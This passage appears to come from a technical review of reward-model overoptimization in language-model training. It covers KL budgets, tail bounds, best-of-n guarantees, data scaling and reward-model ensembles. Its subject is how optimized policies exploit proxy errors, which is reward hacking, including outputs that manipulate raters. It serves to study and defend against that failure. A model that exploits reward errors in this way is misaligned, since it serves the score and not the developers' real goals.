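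Exploits can cause a downturn without being harmful. If the exploits here had a true reward of 0, true reward would climb to 0.625 at 1.83 nats and then return to 0 as they replaced the good outputs. If they had a true reward of 1, the same as the good outputs, true reward would never fall, even though the proxy would still overrate them by a full point.

In principle, the developers could predict the whole curve from samples of the base policy, without optimizing anything. Shapira and colleagues show that the gain at any λ equals the covariance of V and exp(λU) under the base policy, divided by Z. But the exploits have to appear in the sample. A hundred outputs from this base policy contain no exploit about 90% of the time, and a developer who saw none would predict that true reward keeps rising as λ grows.

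Khalaf and colleagues produced the same pattern with real text. They generated 60,000 answers to a single summarization prompt and scored them with a reward model. They defined the true reward as equal to the score, except among the top-scoring answers, where it fell as the score rose. As n grew, the true reward from best-of-n rose and then fell. Their remedy is soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λU). When the score was wrong only for the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

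They also describe four possible curves for true reward as optimization gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state as a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but this is too strong. If the example also includes a fourth kind of output, with a base probability of one in a billion, a proxy reward of 4 and a true reward of 10, then true reward under tilting rises, falls below zero and eventually rises toward 10. The claim does hold for tilting and best-of-n if average true reward has a single peak as proxy reward increases. So a developer who sees true reward fall can't be sure that it will keep falling, although it would be unwise to count on a recovery.

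### Unbiased errors can still mislead

A reward model can be unsafe even if its errors average zero at every level of quality, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. True reward V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The reward model is therefore exactly right about the best and worst outputs, and it overrates mediocre ones as often as it underrates them.

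Suppose we select outputs whose score exceeds a threshold t, and then raise t. The probability of an excellent output, with V itself above t, shrinks roughly like exp(−t²/2). The probability of a mediocre output with an error large enough to pass shrinks more slowly, roughly like exp(−t²/8), because the errors have twice the standard deviation. Mediocre outputs therefore soon make up nearly the whole selection.

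| Share of outputs selected | KL (nats) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 14% | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 0.34 |
| 1.8% | 4.0 | 0.32 |
| 0.02% | 8.3 | 0.46 |

Without errors, selecting the top 1.8% would give a true reward of about 2.4. Kwa and colleagues state that true reward returns to 0 in the limit. With normal errors the limit is 1, the upper edge of the band, because mediocre outputs at the top of the band need a slightly smaller error to clear a high threshold. Their conclusion still holds, since true reward would grow without bound if the error were light-tailed and independent of V, and changing the band can make the limit as low as one likes. If the errors occur only for V between −0.01 and 0.01, the limit is 0.01. If they occur only for V between −3 and −2, true reward first rises, because the score is exact for nearly all outputs, and then falls to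 −2 in the limit.

Whether true reward turns down depends on which outputs have the widest errors, because strong selection favors those outputs even if the errors average to zero. A reward model can therefore be accurate on average across the whole range of quality and still fail under strong optimization. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence between error and true reward explains the downturns that Gao and colleagues measured, since the reward models they tested seemed to be light-tailed. They suggest that optimizing for high error may activate features of the reward model that people dislike, but they haven't shown which features. They also leave open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

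### Rare errors and common errors

A small KL budget protects only against errors on outputs that the base policy rarely produces. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* shows this with an exact calculation on five outputs and two proxies.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
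| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A, which overrates the rare outputs d and e, produces the rise and fall described above. True reward peaks at λ ≈ 6 with tilting and at n = 8 with best-of-n, in both cases at a KL divergence of a little over 1 nat from the base policy. With best-of-n, true reward falls below the base policy's at n = 87. A policy that always gives output e has a KL divergence of 5.3 nats.

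Proxy B is nearly perfect on four of the outputs but greatly overrates a, the most common one, so true reward falls as soon as optimization begins. Best-of-2, at a KL divergence of 0.17 nats, lowers it from 0.31 to 0.18. Because a has half of the base probability, a policy that always gives a has a KL divergence of only log 2, or about 0.69 nats, and its true reward is 0. This policy is optimal under proxy B, so a KL budget of 0.69 nats or more doesn't constrain the optimization.

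The covariance identity distinguishes the two proxies before any optimization. Among the base policy's outputs, the covariance of proxy and true reward is +0.10 for proxy A and −0.03 for proxy B. Developers who rate a few hundred of these outputs by hand can therefore expect to catch an error like B's. They will learn much less about an error like A's, so limiting KL matters there, though it doesn't replace rating outputs.

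The calculation also includes a restricted optimizer, a rough stand-in for rewriting a chatbot's instructions instead of retraining it. It can shift probability only in one fixed direction, up to a limit. Under proxy A it ends at a true reward of 0.60, close to the peak, because the limit stops it before output e takes over. Under proxy B it ends at 0.04. These figures come from five invented outputs, but the logic doesn't depend on the particular numbers. An error that is the same for every output does no harm at any budget, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

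### When the score leaves something out

So far the dependence between error and true reward has been an assumption. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why we should expect this dependence whenever a score ignores something people care about and resources are limited.

In one model, the state of the world has several attributes. Human utility increases with each of them, but a constraint prevents all of them from being high at once. A robot keeps increasing a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The first theorem shows that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, so the process would not have settled.

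Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with revenue and quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, which gives a utility of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and quality. As the system shifts resources toward them, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy can still improve, so the system continues until revenue and quality are both 7.1 and the other two are 0 (assuming they can't go lower). Utility is then 14.1, less than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the gain eventually turned into a loss for every pair of attributes they put in the proxy.

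The error in this example is minus the sum of diversity and well-being. Early on, trading them for revenue raises true reward, because they are plentiful and revenue is scarce. Later, the same trade lowers true reward, even though the proxy hasn't changed.

Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Suppose that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility is closed and bounded. Then optimizing any incomplete proxy far enough brings utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. This typically applies when each attribute has diminishing returns. If the set is unbounded for some level, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot can push to its highest value while utility keeps returning to that level. The result doesn't depend on the robot's optimization method.

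The theorem describes the limit of optimization and doesn't give the point where true reward starts to fall, so a developer can't use it to work out how many nats are safe. It also assumes that the robot can reach any trade-off the constraint allows, which a policy with a KL budget can't do. Gao and colleagues still saw a resemblance between this failure and the one they observed, since a reward model that ignores a relevant feature will keep rewarding the other features past the point where they help.

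Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to require the robot to leave the omitted attributes exactly as they were. The proxy can then be chosen so that every gain in it is an equal gain in utility, but this requires a list of the omitted attributes, which nobody has. The second is for people to replace the proxy at regular intervals with one built from the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement if the robot moves slowly enough and never destroys resources for nothing. If the robot might destroy resources for nothing, the best guarantee is a gain of zero, which people get by switching it off at once.

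*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same pattern in agents that act over many steps. Aouad and colleagues summarize a geometric explanation by Karwowski and colleagues. Each policy has an occupancy measure, the share of time it spends in each state and action, which is a point in a flat-sided region. Proxy and true reward can rise together while optimization moves through the interior of this region. Once it reaches certain faces, it can improve the proxy further only by moving in a direction that lowers true reward. Stopping before that point always gives up some proxy reward, and also gives up true reward if the proxy is close enough to it, according to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

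## What does a KL budget guarantee when errors have light tails?

When tails are light, a KL budget limits how far any average can move, even if errors depend on true reward in ways that nobody has measured. The limit comes from one inequality, which holds for every policy π and every function f of the outputs:

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + log E₀[exp(f)].

Here E₀ is the average over the base policy's outputs. Mathematicians call this bound the entropy inequality, or the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. The proof uses π_f, the base policy reweighted by exp(f) and normalized. The KL divergence of π from π_f equals KL(π‖π₀) − E_π[f] + log E₀[exp(f)]. Since KL divergence is never negative, the inequality follows.

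### The square-root bound

Let Y be any quantity that varies between outputs, such as true reward or error, and let μ be its average under the base policy. Y has normal-like tails of scale σ (the technical term is sub-Gaussian) if

log E₀[exp(t(Y − μ))] ≤ t²σ²/2

for every t, positive or negative. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality. Now take a policy with a KL divergence of at most K and put f = t(Y − μ) into the entropy inequality, with t positive. Dividing by t gives

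E_π[Y] − μ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every positive t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where

E_π[Y] − μ ≤ σ√(2K).

Applying the same steps to −Y limits how far the average can fall. So a budget of half a nat can move an average by at most σ in either direction, 2 nats by 2σ and 8 nats by 4σ. The budget can also be an average over prompts, because the average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.

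Aouad and colleagues use this argument to prove their limit on true reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, applies the argument to reward model scores and points out that no training algorithm can exceed the limit. If Y is normal, tilting by Y reaches the limit exactly.

If a quantity always stays within a range of width M, σ is at most M/2, so its average moves by at most M√(K/2). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* derives this bound for errors and warns that it can be loose. If true and proxy reward both lie between 0 and 1, the error lies between −1 and 1, so M is 2. When the average error starts at 0, the bound reaches 1 at a budget of half a nat, so it adds nothing for larger budgets. Mroueh considers bounded rewards unrealistic because most reward models end in a layer that can output any number.

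### How far the proxy can mislead

Applied to V, the bound implies that true reward can't fall by more than σ_V√(2K), where σ_V is the scale of V's tails. This is weak protection, since it allows a loss of 4.5σ_V at 10 nats. The bound also depends on V's lower tail, which was the longer one in the gold scores that Aouad and colleagues examined.

Applied to the error, the bound is more useful. The gain in true reward is the gain in proxy reward minus the rise in average error, so

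gain in true reward ≥ gain in proxy reward − σ_X√(2K),

where σ_X is the scale of the error's tails. Developers can measure the proxy gain and the KL divergence during training. If the proxy gain is larger than σ_X√(2K), true reward must have risen, whether or not the errors are independent of it. In the earlier case of independent, standard normal V and X, tilting with 8 nats raises proxy reward by 5.7. The error accounts for at most 4 of that, so true reward has risen by at least 1.7. (The actual gain is 2.8.)

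The difficulty in using the bound is knowing σ_X, which is never smaller than the error's standard deviation and can be much larger. In the earlier example with ordinary outputs, good outputs and exploits, the error was 7 on one output in a thousand and 0 on the rest. Its standard deviation is 0.22, but the smallest σ_X that satisfies the definition is 1.88. At λ = 3 and 1.35 nats, the proxy gain is 0.75. A developer who mistakenly used 0.22 for σ_X would conclude that the average error had risen by at most 0.36 and true reward by at least 0.38. In fact the average error has risen by 0.85, and true reward has fallen by 0.10.

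With the correct σ_X the bound holds, but it is too loose to show that true reward rose. At λ = 1, true reward has risen by 0.10, while the bound allows the error to rise by 0.75, five times the proxy gain. Rare, large errors are technically light-tailed if they have a maximum size, but they make σ_X large and the guarantee nearly useless.

### What the first step buys

For small budgets there is a sharper result, and it doesn't require σ_X. The small-budget formula for tilting, written in the same form as the bound, is

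gain in true reward ≈ ρ · σ_V · √(2K),

where σ_V now means the standard deviation of V, and ρ is again the correlation between proxy and true reward among the base policy's outputs. For normal rewards, ρ is therefore the fraction of the largest possible gain that the proxy delivers. A proxy with a correlation of 0.5 gets half the gain that perfect knowledge of V would get from the same budget.

A small tilt raises true reward if ρ is positive and lowers it if ρ is negative. At ρ = 0 the leading term is zero, and the sign of the next term, which is proportional to K, determines whether true reward rises or falls. The approximation applies only to proxies that can be tilted, which excludes heavy-tailed proxy rewards.

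If V and U are jointly normal, the formula is exact at every budget, and true reward never falls as the budget grows when ρ is positive. Otherwise, the formula can quickly become inaccurate as the budget grows. In the example with exploits, ρ is 0.77. At 0.08 nats, the formula predicts a gain of 0.105 and the actual gain is 0.104. At 1.35 nats, it predicts a gain of 0.43, but true reward falls by 0.10. A high correlation on the base policy's outputs alone therefore justifies only a small KL budget.

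*Steered Not Stirred* (2026) gives another view of the first step by comparing the policy tilted by the proxy with the ideal policy, which is tilted by V at the same λ. For small λ, the KL divergence between these two policies is about λ²·Var(X)/2, while the divergence between the ideal policy and the base policy is about λ²·Var(V)/2. So if the error varies less than true reward does, a small tilt by the proxy lands closer to the ideal policy than the base policy was. The step can still increase true reward when the error varies more, since a positive correlation between the proxy and V is enough.

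### Does light-tailed error let true reward grow without limit?

Theorem 2 of Kwa and colleagues covers any light-tailed quantity Y, including one with an exponential tail, so it doesn't require tails as light as a normal distribution's. If the KL divergence K from the base distribution is bounded, the average of Y is bounded too, and it returns to its base value μ as K goes to 0. Both parts follow from the entropy inequality. When the upper tail is light, E₀[exp(t(Y − μ))] is finite for some positive t, which limits the rise in the average to K/t plus a term that depends on t but not on K. As K goes to 0, this limit also goes to 0 if t shrinks more slowly than K.

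For sub-gamma tails, which range from normal-like to exponential, Mroueh proves a bound of σ√(2K) + cK, where c measures how close the tail is to exponential. For an exponential error with mean 1, both σ and c are 1. At a budget of 7.1 nats, the bound is 10.9, and the largest rise that any policy can achieve is 9.4. The largest rise for a standard normal error at the same budget is 3.8. The guarantee for an exponential error therefore grows almost in proportion to the budget.

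By Theorem 4, if V and X are both light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution, then the true reward of the optimal policy under a KL penalty goes to infinity as the penalty weight goes to 0. The formal statement omits the assumption that V and X are independent, but Kwa and colleagues list it as a requirement in their discussion.

The theorem fails for an exponential error, which is light-tailed under the paper's definition. Let V be standard normal and let X be an independent exponential error with rate 1. Because V and X are independent, tilting shifts each separately, raising V's mean from 0 to λ and X's from 1 to 1/(1 − λ). The total KL divergence is λ²/2 from V plus λ/(1 − λ) + log(1 − λ) from X.

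Tilting is possible only for λ below 1, so no optimal policy exists when the penalty weight, 1/λ, is 1 or less. If KL is capped rather than penalized, an optimal policy exists for every budget, but its average true reward is λ, which is always below 1.

| λ | KL (nats) | True reward, exponential error | Rise in average error | True reward with a standard normal error, same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
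| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 7.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 95 | 0.99 | 99 | 9.7 |

With a standard normal error, true reward is √K, which grows without bound. The normal and exponential errors have the same standard deviation, and the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.71 in both cases, so a developer who knew only those numbers couldn't tell the cases apart. With the exponential error, true reward never falls, but it levels off while proxy reward keeps rising. At 7.1 nats, 6.7 go into raising the error and only 0.4 into raising V.

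The printed proof of Theorem 4 doesn't rule this out. Its last step takes the limit of an inequality with the average true reward on both sides and sets the right-hand one to infinity, which assumes the conclusion. The theorem does hold for independent V and X if both tails are lighter than every exponential. Then λ can grow without limit and, because V is unbounded, tilting raises its average without limit. If only V has an exponential tail, a penalty can again leave no optimum, but true reward still rises without limit under a growing cap, so the crucial condition is the one on the error's tail.

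*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tail by an exponent θ, where the chance of exceeding x shrinks at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants. Normal-like tails have θ = 2, exponential tails have θ = 1, and heavy tails have θ below 1. Theorem 4's requirement holds for errors with θ above 1 but fails at θ = 1.

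### Selection above a cutoff

Theorem 6 concerns an agent that keeps only outputs with a proxy reward above a threshold t. Suppose the error X and the true reward V are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to 0 as t grows. Then the average true reward of the selected outputs goes to infinity as the threshold rises, even if V has a heavy tail.

For any level c, an output with V below c needs an error above t − c to pass the threshold t, while an error above t − c − 1 is enough for an output with V above c + 1. If each extra unit of error becomes ever harder to find as t rises, outputs with V below c eventually make up a negligible share of the selection. This is true for every c, so the average V of the selected outputs grows without bound.

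For an exponential error, the ratio P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) is 1/e at every threshold, so the theorem doesn't apply. If V is standard normal, selecting outputs above a cutoff has the same ceiling of 1 on average true reward as tilting, but approaches it at a lower KL divergence. Selecting the top 6.6% of outputs uses 2.7 nats and gives an average true reward of 0.99, compared with 0.8 for tilting at the same KL divergence.

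Kwa and colleagues also simulated the normal case, with V having twice the standard deviation of X. They took the best of up to 65,536 samples, and average true reward rose throughout that range.

An earlier essay, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, states the light-tail result informally and requires errors with tails lighter than an exponential, such as normal or bounded errors. It advises that one can optimize as hard as one likes when errors are light-tailed. That advice depends on the true value V and the error X being independent, which the essay describes as unrealistic. Complicated plans, for example, tend to have larger effects and are also harder to judge, so V and X both vary more among them. There are exceptions, such as formal proofs, which a computer can check.

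A reviewer of the essay went further and argued that errors don't behave like independent noise at all. A proxy is usually accurate in the ordinary cases that led people to choose it, but it may be unrelated to the goal elsewhere. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of inanimate copies of faces. An expert's rating of a proposal normally tracks its quality, but not if the proposal is skilled manipulation.

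The objection matters because light tails alone don't guarantee either theorem's conclusion. In the earlier counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, normal errors affect only mediocre outputs, and selection pushes true reward toward a limit of 1. Tilting has the same limit, because the total weight of the mediocre outputs grows roughly like exp(2λ²), while the total weight of the others grows only like exp(λ²/2). The square-root bound still applies to such errors, but it only limits the damage and doesn't guarantee a gain.

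### Guarantees for best-of-n

Several papers bound the result of best-of-n directly, and they differ mainly in what they assume about the error. Mroueh makes the strictest assumption, that the proxy is never wrong by more than ε on any output. The average error can then rise by at most 2ε times the total variation distance between the original and optimized policies, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs. For best-of-n, this distance is at most n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)), or 0.25 for n = 2 and 0.78 for n = 16. This increase therefore never exceeds 2ε, however large n becomes.

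For reinforcement learning, Mroueh tries to explain why true reward eventually falls. He proves that the gain in true reward is at most σ√(2K) − δK′, where σ is the scale of the proxy's tails and K′ is the KL divergence of the policy tilted by true reward, assuming that the proxy's overestimate grows at least as fast as δK′. The formula resembles the measured curves, but the resemblance depends mostly on that assumption. If V and X are independent and normal, the overestimate grows in proportion to λ while K′ grows with λ², so the assumption fails once λ is large, and true reward keeps rising.

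Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the regret, meaning the gap between the highest possible true reward and what the policy achieves. They assume that both rewards lie between 0 and a maximum, R, and that the proxy gives its top score to some output. For best-of-n with very large n, their bound is

largest error × (√C_proxy + √C_true),

where C_proxy is one over the base probability of the outputs that the proxy ranks highest, and C_true is the same for the truly best outputs. (For finite n there is a further term, which shrinks as n grows.) If both groups have a base probability of one in 10,000, the largest error has to be below R/200 for the bound to be better than the obvious limit of R.

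An elementary argument gives a better bound in that limit. If no error exceeds ε, the output with the highest proxy reward is at most 2ε worse than the best output, since the proxy can underrate the best output by at most ε and overrate the chosen one by at most ε. The bound by Aminian and colleagues is never below 2ε, because C_proxy and C_true are at least 1.

They focus on soft best-of-n, a randomized version of best-of-n. Under some conditions its regret bound is smaller than the one for ordinary best-of-n, though a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the policy is better. They also tested both methods on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, with a language model judging true reward. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline.

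The shape of the tail matters even when rewards are bounded. In *Best-of-Tails* (2026), the proxy runs from 0 to 1, and the regret still depends on how much of the base policy's output lies near the top score.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume much less about the error. They require only that its mean square under the base policy is ε², which is roughly what training a reward model minimizes. Rewards again lie between 0 and R. They compare best-of-n with any chosen target policy, and let C be the target policy's average density ratio over its own outputs, so a large C means that the base policy rarely produces what the target policy does. Up to a constant factor, the regret is at most

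R · C · log(R/ε)/n + ε√n.

The first term falls as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises because best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely, which can multiply the mean squared error by up to n. Huang and colleagues prove that regret can grow this way by constructing cases where it is about ε√n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

For example, suppose one output in 1,000 has an error of 32, the others have none, and the faulty outputs get the highest scores. The root mean square error is about 1, but best-of-1,000 returns a faulty output 63% of the time, so its average error is about 20.

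The four assumptions lead to very different limits on the average error. The comparison sets ε, σ and c to 1 and starts from an average error of 0.

| What is known about the error | Limit on the average error | n = 10 (1.4 nats) | n = 100 (3.6 nats) | n = 1,000 (5.9 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never larger than 1 | 2 × total variation | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Normal-like tails | √(2K) | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
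| Exponential tails | √(2K) + K | 3.1 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| Only its mean square | √n | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |

Best-of-n has a KL divergence of about log n − 1, so a limit of √n grows exponentially with the KL budget. We can therefore justify a budget of only a few nats if we just know that a reward model is accurate on average over ordinary outputs, but a much larger one if we know that its errors have normal-like tails.

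Huang and colleagues derive the best choice of n, which is proportional to ε^(−2/3) when R and C are fixed, again ignoring logarithms. The regret is then proportional to ε^(2/3), and they prove that best-of-n can't improve on this rate in general. The limit on regret for any method that sees only the proxy is lower, at a quarter of ε√C. With an error of 0.001, the two rates differ by roughly a factor of ten. Best-of-n can close most of this gap if no output is much likelier under the target policy than under the base policy. But choosing n well requires knowing ε and C, and Huang and colleagues note that developers may have no way to tell where the downturn begins, especially for a single prompt.

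## How large a budget can a reward model trained on limited data bear?

Developers seldom know how large a reward model's errors are, but they do know how many comparisons they trained it on. Aouad and colleagues ask how the KL budget K should depend on that number. M. Gao and colleagues had already shown that more data gives higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but they found no clean formula for the effect.

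### The data as a second budget

Aouad and colleagues start from a model with a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response has probability p of being admissible for a given prompt, and the policy must pick an admissible one. The comparison data consist of M pairs of responses, chosen without knowing the prompt or the rewards, with the better response in each pair labeled. The base policy has no information about rewards, so its average reward is μ. The optimized policy can use the comparisons and can diverge from the base policy by at most K nats on average.

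Under these assumptions, no policy can raise true reward by more than

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K half is the square-root bound for light tails, and the other half comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which on average at most 2pM are admissible. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, the amount by which the best admissible response in the comparisons beats μ (or 0 if none does).

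For any positive t, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(V − μ)) over those responses. The average of this sum is at most 2pM·exp(t²σ²/2), so the average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This is the expression behind the square-root bound, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. Minimizing it over t gives the result. In effect, the data set a second budget of log(1 + 2pM) nats, and the smaller of the two limits the gain.

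To show that a policy can come reasonably close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues choose √(2M) responses, rounded down, and compare every pair, which takes at most M comparisons and gives the full ranking. Their policy then draws about e^K of the admissible responses at random and keeps the highest-ranked, which uses at most K nats of KL divergence. With noisy labels, they rank each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins, and the resulting loss goes to zero as M grows.

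The difference between the limit and the construction is clearest when every response is admissible (p = 1) and K is large enough not to matter.

| Comparisons | Largest useful budget, upper limit (nats) | Limit on the gain | Responses ranked by the construction | KL for picking the best of them (nats) | Gain from picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 | 3.8σ | 34 | 3.5 | 2.1σ |
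| 6,000 | 9.4 | 4.3σ | 109 | 4.7 | 2.5σ |
| 60,000 | 11.7 | 4.8σ | 346 | 5.8 | 2.9σ |
| 600,000 | 14.0 | 5.3σ | 1,095 | 7.0 | 3.3σ |

Ten times more data adds only about half a standard deviation to the limit on the gain and 2.3 nats to the budget that could be useful. A thousand times more data raises that limit by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM). If it grows more slowly, developers miss possible improvements, and if it grows faster, they risk overoptimization. The growth rate is clear, but it is hard to turn into a number of nats. Even with p = 1 and 60,000 comparisons, the largest useful budget could be anywhere from 5.8 to 11.7 nats. For best-of-n, that range runs from about 900 samples per answer to more than 300,000.

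The value of p adds to the uncertainty. At p = 0.01, the upper limit for 60,000 comparisons falls from 11.7 to 7.1 nats, and the guarantee for the construction doesn't apply until there are 80,000 comparisons. The paper describes its upper and lower bounds as within a factor of √2 of each other. This is right in the limit of many comparisons with p fixed, but at p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons the factor is still about 2.

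Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylized measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. Real reward models generalize to score answers that appeared in no comparison, but this model leaves generalization out because its rewards are independent. So we can't look up p for a given reward model. But once pM is well above 1, ten times more comparisons justify at most 2.3 more nats of budget, whatever p is.

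### A limit without a downturn

The theorem caps the gain but doesn't imply that true reward will fall. In the construction, the proxy reward of a response is its expected true reward given the comparisons. Since the policy depends on the rewards only through those comparisons, its average proxy reward equals its average true reward, and raising one raises the other. Under this proxy, a budget far above log(pM) is wasted but doesn't lower true reward.

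The warning about overoptimization therefore rests on the measured curves. When there is no evidence about an unfamiliar answer, the ideal proxy gives it the average score, μ, but a trained reward model may extrapolate and give it a very high score.

### Peak reward from 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 prompts that people had written on LMArena, a site for comparing chatbots. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chatbot wrote 600 answers to each prompt, which the team grouped into 300 pairs. The gold model marked the better answer in each pair, and the team trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then fitted a + b·f(M) to the peak gold rewards of ten models, with four candidates for f.

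For the 0.6-billion proxy, the fit with √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks (R²). The fit with log M explained 99.0%, √M 80.3%, and M 57.1%. Growth in proportion to M or √M is clearly wrong. √log M and log M are much harder to tell apart because their curves have almost the same shape over this range. If they agree at both ends, they differ in the middle by only 4% of the total rise.

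√log M also fitted well in the other settings, with R² between 0.947 and 0.992 across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method. The paper's headline range of 97% to 99% covers only noiseless labels. When noise changed a third of the labels, R² was between 0.947 and 0.963. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted slightly better than √log M when labels were noisy, but the difference was not statistically significant in any of its four settings. √log M was significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

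Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons, M, by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so 600 comparisons came from two prompts and 300,000 from a thousand. Some of the benefit may come from the variety of prompts, and extra comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

Most importantly, the fits cover only the height of the peak, while the advice concerns its position. The best-of-n law links the two, since under it the peak gain is α/2 times the distance d at the peak. If α didn't depend on the data, a gain proportional to √log M would therefore put the peak at a KL proportional to log M. But Gao and colleagues found that α and β both change with the amount of data, in no clean pattern.

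### Larger reward models and the 2,000-comparison threshold

The size of the reward model has a more regular effect. When Gao and colleagues varied only this size, α and β for best-of-n changed smoothly, roughly with its logarithm. For reinforcement learning, they could use one value of α for all sizes, and only β fell as the reward models grew. They interpret β as mostly the extremal Goodhart effect, which would make larger reward models more robust to unfamiliar answers.

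A small drop in β moves the peak much farther out, because the peak distance for reinforcement learning is exp(α/β − 1). If α/β is 2 and a larger reward model lowers β by 20%, α/β rises to 2.5, the KL at the peak grows by a factor of 2.7, and the peak gain grows by 32%.

Gao and colleagues found that, below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A shortage of training steps wasn't the cause, since four passes through 2,000 comparisons gave no more gold reward than one, while a single pass through 8,000 did much better. The loss on held-out comparisons was 0.686 after one pass through the 2,000, 0.684 after four, and 0.655 after one pass through the 8,000. Guessing gives 0.693.

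Larger proxies didn't need noticeably less data to cross the threshold, but this contradicted other internal OpenAI findings, and the team suspected the result might be specific to their set-up. Newer data from Aouad and colleagues support that suspicion. At least two of the ten models in each of their fits were trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons, yet a smooth curve fitted the results for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy almost perfectly.

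Gao and colleagues also guessed that two reward models with the same held-out loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, later trained five copies of the same reward model with different random seeds. The copy with the highest loss showed no overoptimization, while some with lower losses did, which is a reason not to rely on the guess for individual models.

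### Ensembles

If copies of a reward model make different errors, their disagreement could show which scores to distrust. Coste and colleagues scored each answer with all five copies and combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. For example, suppose four copies give an answer 1 and the fifth gives it 6. The mean is 2, the lowest score is 1, and the mean minus half the variance is 0. An answer that all five copies score at 1.5 loses to this one under the mean but beats it under the other two rules.

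"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" repeated the gold-model experiment with open models, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia chatbot and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs, 25% of the labels were flipped, since human raters disagree about that often. Without flipped labels, it was hard to produce any downturn with best-of-n, even at n = 12,500 (8.4 nats). With flipped labels, single reward models overoptimized, and so did the mean of the ensemble. Two more cautious rules, which used the ensemble's lowest score or penalized disagreement among its members, did not overoptimize, and their final gold reward was about 75% higher than the average for single models. In head-to-head comparisons on the same prompts, however, the gold model scored the answers chosen by the cautious rules higher only about 58% of the time.

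With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered gold reward considerably. An ensemble therefore lets developers use a much weaker penalty. Four or five reward models were enough, and the ensemble's benefit added to that of larger reward models and more data.

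The KL values in these reinforcement learning runs, which reach 150 nats, can't be compared directly with those for best-of-n. Coste and colleagues estimated KL as half the average squared logarithm of the density ratio, which is accurate only when the policies are close. For a selection with a KL of 10 nats, this estimator would give 50 nats if applied to whole answers.

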